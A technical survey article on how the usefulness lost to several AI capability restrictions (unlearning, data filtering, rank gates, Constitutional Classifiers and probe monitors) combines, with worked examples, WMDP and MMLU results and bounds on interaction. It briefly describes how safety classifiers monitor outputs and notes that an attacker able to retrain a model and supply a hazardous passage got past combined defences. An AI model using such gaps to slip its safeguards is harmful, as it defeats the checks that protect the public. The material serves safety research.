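# Combined utility loss from several AI capability restrictions

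## Capability restrictions and how their cost is counted

A capability restriction is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, intended to make one kind of ability or knowledge unavailable. Developers of large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write) apply restrictions mostly to hazardous subjects, such as how to grow a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. Any restriction may also remove some ordinary ability. Combined utility loss is the ordinary usefulness a model loses when several restrictions are applied at once. It can be much larger than separate tests of each restriction would suggest.

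Most direct measurements of the utility loss come from models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are small by commercial standards, and it is mostly unknown whether the results carry over to large ones.

### Where a restriction can act

Developers can restrict a capability as early as training, by filtering the data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect keywords, or 8 to 9% of the documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier to mark individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as medical. Training skipped those tokens but kept the rest of the document.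 They used medicine as a proxy for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous ability.

Once training is over, a developer can still change the weights. Machine unlearning is further training that aims to erase knowledge the model already has. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this by minimising a sum of two terms:

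training objective = forget term + α × retain term

The method, called CUT and in its later form RMU, combines a forget term and a retain term. The forget term falls as the model's internal activity on hazardous text moves toward that of a novice in the subject. The retain term rises as its activity on ordinary text drifts from that of the original model, and α sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term.

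A third option limits the network while it runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) split weight matrices into an ordered series of components. A setting called a rank gate controls how many of those components are used, and it can change with each request. Because nothing is removed from the weights, the next request can run at full capability.

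Filters work on the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built for its Claude models, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys current practice, the output classifier scores a reply token by token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. To prevent biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier and then a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the response. Anthropic has since moved to a staged design as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage is a linear probe, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity and uses very little compute, and the second is a more compute-intensive combination of probe and classifier.

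The last place to apply a restriction is an agent's equipment. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as search or a database, and may keep a memory between steps. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both benign and harmful uses) and put that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can access. Everyone else would use the model without the database. They did not build this, but it is plausible because their filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

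### Why one deployment carries several

That same experiment gives one reason to stack restrictions, which is that each leaves gaps. Filtering the training data did nothing against a hazardous passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop the model from using the passage, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the two together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone. (An attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the passage still got through.)

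Li and colleagues drew up separate threat models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They unlearned biology and cybersecurity in the same model by alternating between the two during training. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

A virologist and an anonymous visitor also have different claims to virology knowledge, and Li and colleagues proposed that providers serve the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved ones. Two versions are manageable, but the number of combinations grows quickly with many user groups and many hazards. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) point out that each distinct level of access then needs its own filter policy or its own copy of the model, which somebody has to train, evaluate and maintain. They instead keep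 one set of weights and give each user a profile that specifies the setting of every rank gate. A user who falls under two restrictions gets both, so the combined loss matters in practice.

Requirements change after a model is released. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) lists new regulations, outdated facts and copyrighted material found in the training data as reasons. Retraining from scratch each time is expensive, so developers apply each new change to a model that already has the earlier ones.

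### The two question sets

A restriction's target domain is the ability or knowledge it should remove. The retain set is the set of tasks on which the model should do as well as before. Most experiments on combined restrictions measure the target domain with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions, and take the retain set from MMLU, another such set.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that lie close to hazardous knowledge without revealing it, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The version described in their paper has 4,157 questions, but later work generally uses 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity). The score is only a proxy for the ability to help with a weapon. A model with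 a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it might still be unable to combine what it knows.

MMLU is older and much broader. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine, mostly from practice material for real exams. To score a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and took the most probable letter as its answer.

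Questions in both sets have four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right on average. A drop to this chance level is the largest reduction in WMDP accuracy that the test can meaningfully measure. Accuracy well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can only avoid correct answers systematically if it can still identify them, so Vanagas and colleagues give no credit for suppression below chance. The chance level also limits how much a model can lose on the retain set. A model that starts at 58% on MMLU is only 33 points above chance, so losing 10 points removes a larger share of its measurable knowledge than it would for a model that starts at 90%.

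The 25% figure assumes that the answer options contain no clues to the correct answer, but on WMDP they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model that scores 40% there may know very little biology. They therefore also tested on the 868 biology questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

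The choice of MMLU subjects for the retain set matters a good deal. Vanagas and colleagues used seven. College biology, chemistry and computer science are adjacent to the restricted domains, one for each hazard, while philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics are distant from them. Some damage to adjacent subjects is expected, but it is harder to justify a restriction on chemistry that damages philosophy.

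### Measures of loss

Collateral loss is accuracy on the retain set before a restriction minus accuracy after it, in percentage points. A model that falls from 70% to 68% has a collateral loss of 2 points. The loss is negative if the restricted model scores higher than the original.

Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right. It doesn't measure the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one. If the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 2, the margin is 3. A restriction that cuts the margin to 0.5 leaves the answer correct and the collateral loss at zero, although a small further change could now make the answer wrong. The item counts as lost only when the margin falls below zero. Because accuracy misses these reductions in margin, no formula can bound the combined loss using only the separate losses.

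Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model still writes normally, so researchers use perplexity for that. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in some text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. The perplexity ratio is the restricted model's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the unrestricted model's, so 1.00 means no loss of fluency and a rise from 10 to 11 gives 1.10. Vanagas and colleagues set their limit for a single profile at 1.10, measured on a general text collection called MiniPile. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of measurement for their smaller models, which scored too poorly on multiple-choice tests for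 the scores to be informative.

Filters leave the model's knowledge intact, so the utility loss comes instead from false refusals, which are harmless requests that get no answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from ordinary Claude traffic, or about 19 conversations. Unlike most of the other measurements here, this one was made on a commercial system, but it does not show how many of the extra refusals were mistaken. Adding 0.38 points of refusals to 1.5 points of accuracy would not give a meaningful total. To compare a filter with a change to the weights, an evaluator has to run both on the same test, for instance by scoring every blocked question as a wrong answer.

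### What "harmless alone" means

A developer who calls a restriction harmless means that its collateral loss stayed below a stated tolerance on a stated test. Changing the tolerance or the test can reverse that verdict, so no restriction is harmless in general.

In the unlearning results of Li and colleagues, whether a restriction counts as harmless depends on the tolerance and the test. On Zephyr-7B, their method cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on its cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Average MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5% to 57.0%, which is harmless with a tolerance of 2 points but not with a tolerance of 1. If the test is MMLU's virology or computer security subject, the restriction fails by a wide margin. Accuracy on both dropped steeply, while college biology and college computer science held up, and the average over 57 subjects hid the damage.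 Li and colleagues attribute it to their retain term, which used general Wikipedia text and so included little that would preserve knowledge of introductory virology. The MMLU average fell further, by 3.9 points, on Yi-34B, the larger of their two models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

A tolerance also has to suit the size of the test. Vanagas and colleagues set theirs at 0.01, or one percentage point. On a subject with fifty questions, that is half a question, but scores can only change by whole questions, so they pooled subjects into larger groups. Even on a few hundred questions, one point is only a few answers, and chance alone could produce a loss that small.

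### Three restrictions, one at a time and together

Take a model that answers 350 of 500 retain-set questions correctly, and three restrictions A, B and C. The numbers are invented.

| Restrictions in force | Correct answers | Accuracy | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 70% | – |
| A | 345 | 69% | 1 point |
| B | 345 | 69% | 1 point |
| C | 350 | 70% | 0 points |
| A, B and C | 290 | 58% | 12 points |

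With a tolerance of one point, all three restrictions pass. The interaction is the combined loss minus what some baseline predicts, and the usual baseline is the sum of the separate losses:

interaction = 12 − (1 + 1 + 0) = 10 points

If the combined loss had been 2 points, the interaction would have been zero. A negative interaction would mean that the restrictions lower performance on some of the same questions, so adding their separate losses counts part of the loss twice.

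With all three restrictions in place, the model gives 60 fewer correct answers. If no restriction turned a wrong answer into a right one, A and B alone account for at most 10 of these losses between them, and C alone accounts for none. The other 50 or more are questions the model answered correctly under each restriction alone, so the three separate accuracy tests could not have identified them. The 10-point figure also doesn't show which restrictions caused the loss. Even C, which causes no loss alone, could be responsible when combined with the others. Finding out would require testing A with B, A with C, and B with C.

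Evaluators should state which baseline they chose. Someone who expects the three restrictions to damage the same questions might predict only the largest separate loss, 1 point, and would report an interaction of 11 points. For perplexity ratios, the natural baseline is the product, because their logarithms add. If two restrictions each have a ratio of 1.05, the expected combined ratio is about 1.10.

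Real interactions can be as large as the invented one. On SmolLM2-1.7B, Vanagas and colleagues made one profile each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. None of the three changed accuracy on the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, so each would pass a tolerance of 2. All three together lowered accuracy by 17.1 points. Even if each profile alone had lowered it by the full 1.6, the sum would be only 4.8, so the interaction was at least 12.3 points. But on Qwen3-1.7B, a model of the same size, the three profiles they deployed had almost no interaction. Together they lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on distant questions that weren't used to choose the profiles, and their separate losses summed to 3.9.

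## Why the separate losses do not bound the combined loss

Vanagas and colleagues proved that no formula can give an informative upper bound on the combined loss from the separate losses alone. A developer would want such a bound because the interaction differs so much between SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B. The proof needs only two restrictions and some arithmetic.

### Two harmless restrictions that lose everything together

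Suppose a model answers every question in a retain set correctly, each with a margin of 1. Restriction A lowers every margin by 0.6, and so does restriction B. Under A alone, each margin is 0.4, which is still positive, so the model gets every question right and A's collateral loss is zero. The same holds for B. Under both restrictions, each margin is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model gets every question wrong.

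Now let f be any formula that promises a ceiling, with losses written as fractions between 0 and 1:

combined loss ≤ f(loss under A alone, loss under B alone)

The formula has to hold for every model, including the one above, where both separate losses are 0 and the combined loss is 1. So f(0, 0) must be at least 1, and since no loss can exceed 1, f(0, 0) = 1. Vanagas and colleagues prove this in Theorem A.7 for any starting margin and any reduction between half of that margin and all of it. A bound of 1 is known without any testing, so the formula adds no information in the case a developer cares about most, where both restrictions caused no loss when tested separately.

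The bound also fails for other values of the separate losses. If A lowers the margin by 1.1 on 5% of the items, B does so on 10% of them, and every other reduction stays at 0.6, the separate losses are 5% and 10%, but the combined loss is still 100%. Testing restrictions in pairs doesn't bound the loss from three of them either. If three restrictions each lower every margin by 0.4, one leaves a margin of 0.6 and any two leave 0.2, so no pair causes any loss, but all three together leave −0.2.

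The example is extreme in one respect, because a badly damaged model would more likely guess than get every answer wrong. Guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, so a model that starts at 70% could lose at most about 45 points. That limit is still no use to a developer who can tolerate a loss of only one point.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it holds whether large combined losses are common or very rare in actual models. It also depends on effects that can build up unseen below a threshold. Filters that only block requests don't have such effects. A harmless request goes unanswered only if at least one filter blocks it, so the combined false refusals can't exceed the sum of the separate ones.

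### The floor under the combined loss

A bound in the other direction does exist, given one assumption: a stricter setting never raises accuracy. A model under both A and B is at least as strict as a model under A alone, so its accuracy can't be higher. The same is true for B. Therefore:

combined loss ≥ the larger of the two separate losses

A stricter rank gate can raise accuracy, even though it only removes computation. When Vanagas and colleagues changed one gate at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements. The combined loss can also be smaller than one of the separate losses. On Qwen3-1.7B, the biology profile alone lost 2.9 points on held-out distant questions, while the biology and cybersecurity profiles together lost 1.4. That difference amounts to a few questions and may well be chance.

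Removing part of a network can help because some parts push toward wrong answers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It has 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word position to another. On a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, disabling one head raised the right name's margin over the wrong one by 1.25 on average. If adding a restriction can raise accuracy by at most s, the floor still holds once it is lowered by s.

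### When margins vary

In a real test, margins vary across questions, so the loss grows gradually as margins fall. Suppose 2% of the questions have margins below 0.3, another 15% have margins between 0.3 and 0.6, and the remaining 83% have margins above 0.6. Restrictions A and B each lower every margin by 0.3, so either one alone loses 2% of the questions. Together they lower every margin by 0.6 and lose 2% + 15% = 17%.

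The separate losses sum to 4%, so the interaction is 13 points, even though A has the same effect on the margins whether or not B is present. The excess arises because reducing a margin does not lower accuracy until the margin crosses zero. This threshold effect does not require the restrictions to interfere with each other inside the network.

The size of the combined loss depends on where the margins lie. Let F(t) be the share of items that the unrestricted model answers correctly with a margin below t. If A lowers every margin by a and B lowers every margin by b, the separate losses are F(a) and F(b), and the combined loss is F(a + b). If margins are spread evenly above zero, F(t) is proportional to t and the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. The combined loss exceeds the sum when few margins are just above zero and more are further up, as in the example. If the two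 groups are swapped, so that 15% of items have margins below 0.3 and 2% have margins between 0.3 and 0.6, each restriction alone causes a 15% loss and both together cause a 17% loss, far less than the sum of 30%.

Developers may unintentionally select restrictions that combine badly. A search that measures only accuracy will accept a restriction that reduces many margins to just above zero, as long as few of them cross it. The search that Vanagas and colleagues ran penalised lost accuracy on the retain set and a predicted loss of fluency, but not a smaller margin on a question the model still got right. The threshold effect can also occur without being designed. With the biology and chemistry profiles on Qwen3-1.7B, margin effects combined roughly linearly, and the model answered 92 questions correctly under each profile alone but got 3 of them wrong under both together.

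### Components that back each other up

Combined losses can also exceed the sum of the separate losses when components inside the network are redundant. Suppose two components can each produce the correct answer on their own, and restriction A disables one while restriction B disables the other. Either restriction alone leaves the margin at 1, because the remaining component still produces the answer. With both in force, neither component can produce it, and the margin falls to −0.2.

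The accuracy results are the same as in the first example: no loss, no loss, then everything. The margins under a single restriction are different. They were 0.4 in the first example and are 1 here, so an evaluator who recorded only accuracy couldn't distinguish the two, and one who recorded margins could. With backups, what B does to the margin depends on whether A is in force, and this is true interaction. Its size is the cross term:

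cross term = (margin drop under A and B) − (margin drop under A) − (margin drop under B)

The pair term, which is the joint drop minus the two single drops, is 0 in the first example and 1.2 in the backup example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction as the second-order term of an exact expansion. For three restrictions, the joint drop is the sum of three single drops, three pair terms and one term that appears only when all three are present. Measuring every pair therefore leaves that last term unknown.

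Calculus shows what makes a cross term large. Let z be the network's internal state at some layer, let m(z) be the gap between the correct answer's score and that of one fixed wrong answer, and let A and B change the state by d_A and d_B. Then:

cross term = −d_Aᵀ H d_B

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, averaged over the parallelogram with corners z, z + d_A, z + d_B and z + d_A + d_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved this form, up to the sign convention, for a single component and everything that bypasses it, and the same algebra works for any two fixed changes to one internal state. So the cross term is at most the length of d_A times the length of d_B times the greatest curvature of m in that region. Halving both changes cuts this limit to a quarter. If the rest of the network responds linearly, the cross term is zero however large the changes are. For restrictions in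 different layers, the formula is only a guide because the earlier restriction alters what the later one does, but the definition of the cross term by subtraction still applies.

### Evidence of backups in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They hadn't expected this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead to backups.

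The best-understood case is a small one. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues disabled all three, the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the backups had limited the drop, the researchers disabled the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal output, and the margin dropped by a further 0.57. The damage from disabling the name movers and backups together was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from disabling each group separately.

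Compensation happens in at least two ways. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes backup heads, which begin to contribute once the name movers are gone, from negative heads, which normally suppress the name and then suppress it less. Some heads labelled "backup" don't fit that description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers contributed about the same whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup head went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

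The same researchers found a backup pattern in a different kind of component. The task was to complete a sentence with the year an event ended, which has to be later than the year it began. Disabling one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each word position separately) lowered the score difference between right and wrong years by 0.374, and disabling the next one lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate drops by a cross term of about 0.22.

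Many pairs of heads instead do less damage together than the sum of their separate losses. In the name task, one group of heads depends on information from earlier heads, and all 36 pairs drawn from these two groups showed this pattern. Once one head in such a sequence is disabled, disabling another does less additional damage. Disabling all 144 heads in the model lowered the margin by 3.68, while disabling only the 26 heads that researchers associate with the task lowered it by about 4.8, because the remaining heads then pushed the model toward the wrong name.

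Compensation isn't limited to GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than the models in most restriction experiments. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found incomplete compensation across model families and sizes, including in Pythia-1B. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that together help a model continue the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers disabled most other MLP neurons in the same layers, then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones, using a distance that is 0 when they are identical. The distance was 4.56 with none of the six working and 0.06 with all of them. One particular neuron alone brought it down to 0.68, and adding a suitable second one brought it to 0.07, so a restriction that disabled the other four would appear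 to cause almost no loss.

The evidence at the upper end of the usual size range is thin and points toward overlap. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), researchers disabled attention heads and MLP components in medical language models, separately and together. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the joint effect was clearly smaller than the sum of the separate effects, by 24%. Differences in the other models were too small to interpret without repeating the experiment. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports more consistent overlap in a model of gene activity in single cells, which isn't a language model. Removing three features together had less effect than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and more in only 0.14%. "Redundancy" in that title means overlapping effects. People also call backup components redundant, but disabling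 a component together with its backup has more effect than the sum.

Language models do have backups, but there is no good reason to assume that cross terms usually make combined losses worse. These experiments also disabled parts already linked to a narrow behaviour, so they don't show whether a chemistry restriction tends to disable the backups for whatever a biology restriction has disabled.

### Three baselines for "no interaction"

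Whether two restrictions count as interacting depends on the combined loss the evaluator would expect if they didn't interact. Geneticists studying pairs of mutations call the equivalent expectation the neutrality function, and *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* argues for choosing it so that most pairs count as non-interacting. To apply this to restrictions, an evaluator would test many pairs and see which baseline usually predicts the combined loss.

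One baseline adds the accuracy losses. Another multiplies the retained fractions, so two restrictions that each keep 98% of the correct answers should together keep 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* compares the corresponding formulas for yeast growth and shows that they give diverging results on the same data. If the losses are p and q as fractions of the original score, adding predicts a combined loss of p + q and multiplying predicts p + q − pq, a difference of pq. For losses of 2% each, the difference is 0.04% of the original score, which no ordinary test could detect. For losses of 30% and 40%, it is 12%. Adding can also predict a loss above 100%, which multiplying never does. The two baselines agree on a suitable scale, because a multiplicative model becomes additive after taking logarithms, as *Bayesian hierarchical modelling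 for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) notes.

A more demanding baseline sums the margin effects. For each question, the evaluator subtracts both measured reductions from the original margin, then counts the results below zero. The table applies all three baselines to the invented cases above, assuming the model starts with every answer correct.

| Case | Loss under each alone | Loss under both | Prediction: add losses | Prediction: multiply retained fractions | Prediction: add margin effects |
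|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All margins 1, each restriction takes 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Varied margins, each restriction takes 0.3 | 2% | 17% | 4% | 3.96% | 17% |
| Backups, where only losing both hurts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For restrictions that pass a tight tolerance, it hardly matters whether the evaluator adds or multiplies, but the choice between accuracy and margins matters a great deal. Comparing the result with the accuracy baseline shows how far separate accuracy tests understated the damage, while finding out whether the restrictions interfere inside the network requires the margin baseline.

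The two comparisons can also be combined. Suppose the separate losses sum to 4 points, the margin baseline predicts 17, and the measured combined loss is 20. The measured loss then exceeds the sum by 16 points, of which 13 come from the threshold and 3 from true interaction.

The margin calculation can mislead because the best wrong answer can change. Suppose the correct answer leads option B by 1 and option C by 2, and each of two restrictions cuts the lead over C by 1. Either restriction alone leaves the margin at 1, since B is still at least as close as C. Together they cut the lead over C to 0, so the margin drops to 0 even though their effects on the scores are additive. Recording the lead over each wrong option separately avoids mistaking this for a backup.

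### A bound that uses margins

The theorem rules out a bound that uses only the separate accuracy losses. Vanagas and colleagues don't offer a replacement, but one follows quickly once the margins are known. Let a be the most that A lowers any item's margin, b the most that B does, and x the largest cross term on any item (or 0 if none is positive). With both restrictions in force, no margin can fall by more than a + b + x. An item the model used to get right can go wrong only if its original margin was smaller than that. Therefore:

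combined loss ≤ F(a + b + x)

Items that change from wrong to right only reduce the net loss. In the case with varied margins, a and b are 0.3 and x is 0, so the bound is F(0.6) = 17%, which is the exact loss. When every margin is 1 and each restriction lowers it by 0.6, the bound is F(1.2) = 100%, which is also exact. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound depends on information that the accuracy scores do not include.

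If the bound uses the largest reduction on any item, a single unusual question can make the bound too high to be useful. A looser version allows exceptions. If both restrictions together lower the margin by at most t on all but a share p of the items, the combined loss is at most F(t) + p. With t = 0.6 and 5% exceptions, the bound would be 17% + 5% = 22%.

Separate tests of A and B can't bound the combined loss because they can't reveal the cross term x. In the backup example, a and b are both 0, and the entire loss comes from a cross term of 1.2. The curvature limit gives an upper bound on x in principle, but it requires the greatest curvature over a region of a very large internal state, and the bound would probably be too loose to use. It is more practical to run both restrictions together on a sample of questions and measure the cross terms there, but the same runs could measure the combined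 accuracy directly. The margins are still worth recording because they show how close the surviving answers are to failing when the developer adds the next restriction.

### Combining capabilities instead of restrictions

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proved a result about systems that pool their capabilities, which resembles Theorem A.7 but runs in the opposite direction. Spera describes a system by a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each granting a new capability to any system that already has certain others. A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. If one agent has capability u, another has capability v, and the only rule is that u and v together give the forbidden capability f, then each agent is safe alone but the two are unsafe together. For example, u could be reading a customer database, v sending email, and f leaking the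 database.

In the same model, removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe. Adding restrictions removes capabilities, so on Spera's account it does not reduce safety, and by Theorem A.7 the loss is in usefulness. In the framework of Vanagas and colleagues, users who pool their answers do at least as well in every domain as the best of them, so a restriction that holds for each user separately may not hold for the group. If stricter settings never raise accuracy, a configuration that combines several users' permissions also keeps the usefulness each of them had.

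Backup components follow the logic of Spera's rule with presence and absence exchanged. Under Spera's rule, the forbidden capability appears when both ingredients are present, while with backup components, the useful answer disappears when both of its sources are gone. The threshold effect is different because the restrictions have additive effects, and the sudden failure comes from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

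Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the underlying mathematics isn't new, but argues that this simplicity is a strength because it means better-designed components can't remove the problem. That is fair as a point about guarantees, but the counterexample, like Theorem A.7, establishes only that failure is possible. Spera also examined 900 records of tasks that involved several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This shows that joint requirements are common in ordinary tool use, but not how often they lead to anything forbidden.

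## Rank gates inside one model

Since no formula can bound the combined loss in advance, developers have to measure it. Vanagas and colleagues measured it most directly. They used rank gates to restrict two 1.7-billion-parameter models, then tested the models on held-out questions that had played no part in choosing the restrictions. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the three restrictions together lowered accuracy on distant subjects by 17.1 points, although none changed it by more than 1.6 points alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, the combined loss was close to the sum of the individual losses.

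### How a rank gate works

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. A matrix W turns one list of numbers, x, into another, Wx. To install a gate, a developer replaces W with the product of two matrices, B and A, which is the same as a sum of R components:

W ≈ BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_R a_R

Here aᵢ is the i-th row of A and bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Component i multiplies the input by aᵢ to get a single number, then adds bᵢ times that number to the output. A gate set to r keeps the first r components and drops the others:

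W_r = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r

An example matrix has two components, with a₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and b₂ = (0, 1). With the gate fully open, the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 1). With the gate at 1, the second component drops out and the output is (3, 0). The output still has two numbers, so the next layer needs no modification. This makes it possible to add gates to an already trained model. Slimmable networks, an older way of shrinking a network while it runs, remove whole channels, which changes how many numbers pass between layers.

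A gate can drop components only from the end. Any output the matrix can produce at setting r is a mixture of b₁ to b_r, and all of those are still present at r + 1. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, call this the nested subspace property. Because of it, closing a gate never adds new directions to the output, but accuracy won't necessarily fall.

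### Making the reduced settings usable

A standard method called singular value decomposition (SVD) easily splits a trained matrix into components sorted by size, but the model can perform badly once a gate removes some of them. When Rauba and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose catastrophically well before the gates reached low settings. The original training had always used the whole matrix, so it never trained the first components to work without the others. Rauba and van der Schaar saw the same problem in a small image classifier, which they trained at rank 64 and then cut down. It did much worse than classifiers trained at the lower ranks from the start.

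Their remedy is further training in which each batch of text goes through the model twice, once with the gates fully open and once at a randomly chosen lower setting. The first components take part in nearly every pass and the last ones in far fewer, so training puts the most widely useful information first. The two prediction errors, L_R at the full setting and L_r at the reduced one, enter a single objective:

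objective = (e^(−s_R) × L_R + s_R) + (e^(−s_r) × L_r + s_r)

Training adjusts the two s values along with the model's weights. For a given error L, the expression e^(−s) × L + s is smallest when e^(−s) = 1/L, so each error ends up weighted by 1/L. If the error is 2 at the full setting and 4 at the reduced one, their weights tend toward 1/2 and 1/4. Without this correction, the large errors at low settings would dominate training and could make it unstable.

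Rauba and colleagues found that after such training on MiniPile, perplexity stayed near its full-rank value at most settings and rose gradually at the lowest. The conversion may still reduce accuracy, because the new matrices only approximate the old ones and the model has had extra training. Vanagas and colleagues measure every loss relative to the converted model with its gates open, so their figures leave out any accuracy lost in the conversion.

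### From saving compute to limiting access

Rauba and van der Schaar designed the mechanism to save computation. Multiplying by two thin matrices takes less arithmetic than multiplying by one full matrix whenever

r < (d_in × d_out) / (d_in + d_out)

where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output lists. For a square matrix, the limit is half its width. In one of their converted language models, half the arithmetic cost 5 points of accuracy.

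In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues proposed using the same gates for access control. They borrowed computer security's principle of least privilege, that each request should get only the access it needs. In their design, a monitor collects information about a request, an allocator uses this to choose a gate setting, and an enforcer applies the setting inside the network.

In their first tests, Rauba and colleagues moved all the gates together. The models failed hard problems first, which is useful for saving capacity, but how much ability they lost at a given setting depended on the model. When Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 56 of its 896 components, its accuracy at finding one string of letters inside another fell from nearly 100% to 78%. Llama-3.2-1B kept the same fraction, 128 of 2,048, and still scored 97%. They caution that no rank corresponds to a particular ability.

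A single setting for the whole network can't target a subject, so they also moved the gates one at a time. Most gates had little effect on any subject, but a few damaged particular subjects. The effect was usually largest in the matrix that writes an MLP layer's result back into the rest of the network. Combining such gates lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy in chemistry, or in biology and chemistry together, with limited damage to other subjects.

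Rauba and colleagues also hoped that gates would make restrictions easier to combine. Prompts, filters and rules accumulate around a deployed model, and tightening one can change behaviour in unexpected ways. Gates at least have a clear order from open to closed. But that order doesn't guarantee that the utility loss from combining settings is predictable, and the researchers did not test what happens when several separately chosen restrictions apply to one user.

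### Finding one profile per hazard

Vanagas and colleagues put a gate on each of the three MLP matrices in each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 blocks, 84 in total. Each gate has ten levels, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. Most of the useful profiles would close only a few gates. The earlier training recipe hadn't prepared the model for this because it lowered all gates at once, so the researchers alternated that recipe with passes that closed one to three random gates, each to its own level.

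No search can test more than a sliver of 10⁸⁴ profiles. To decide which gates were worth measuring, the researchers first estimated how much each component contributes to the margin:

predicted change in margin = −(sum of cⱼ over all dropped components j)

The contribution cⱼ is the component's activity multiplied by the rate at which the margin changes as that activity moves the output along bⱼ. One forward and backward pass gives every cⱼ, and summing them from the last component backward gives a prediction for every level of every gate. In a check on 24 gate settings, the prediction had the right sign 92% of the time and ranked the settings moderately well (rank correlation 0.61). It increasingly underestimated the damage from large changes, so the researchers used it only to choose candidates, which they then measured directly.

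The predictions added little even there. In a trial on chemistry, a search guided by measurements alone found the same profile as one that also used the predictions, with fewer evaluations. A search that started from random gates reached 71% as much suppression, with 2.8 times as many evaluations. Even the gates predicted to be least specific to chemistry could lower chemistry accuracy by 7.4 points, so chemistry knowledge in this model is evidently easy to damage from many places.

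The search then looked for the profile with the highest score:

score = A − 2T − 100P − F

- A is the average accuracy on the retain set.
- T is the average accuracy on the target domains, with anything below 25% counted as 25%.
- P adds up, over the groups of retained subjects, any loss beyond a tolerance of one point.
- F is the predicted loss of fluency.

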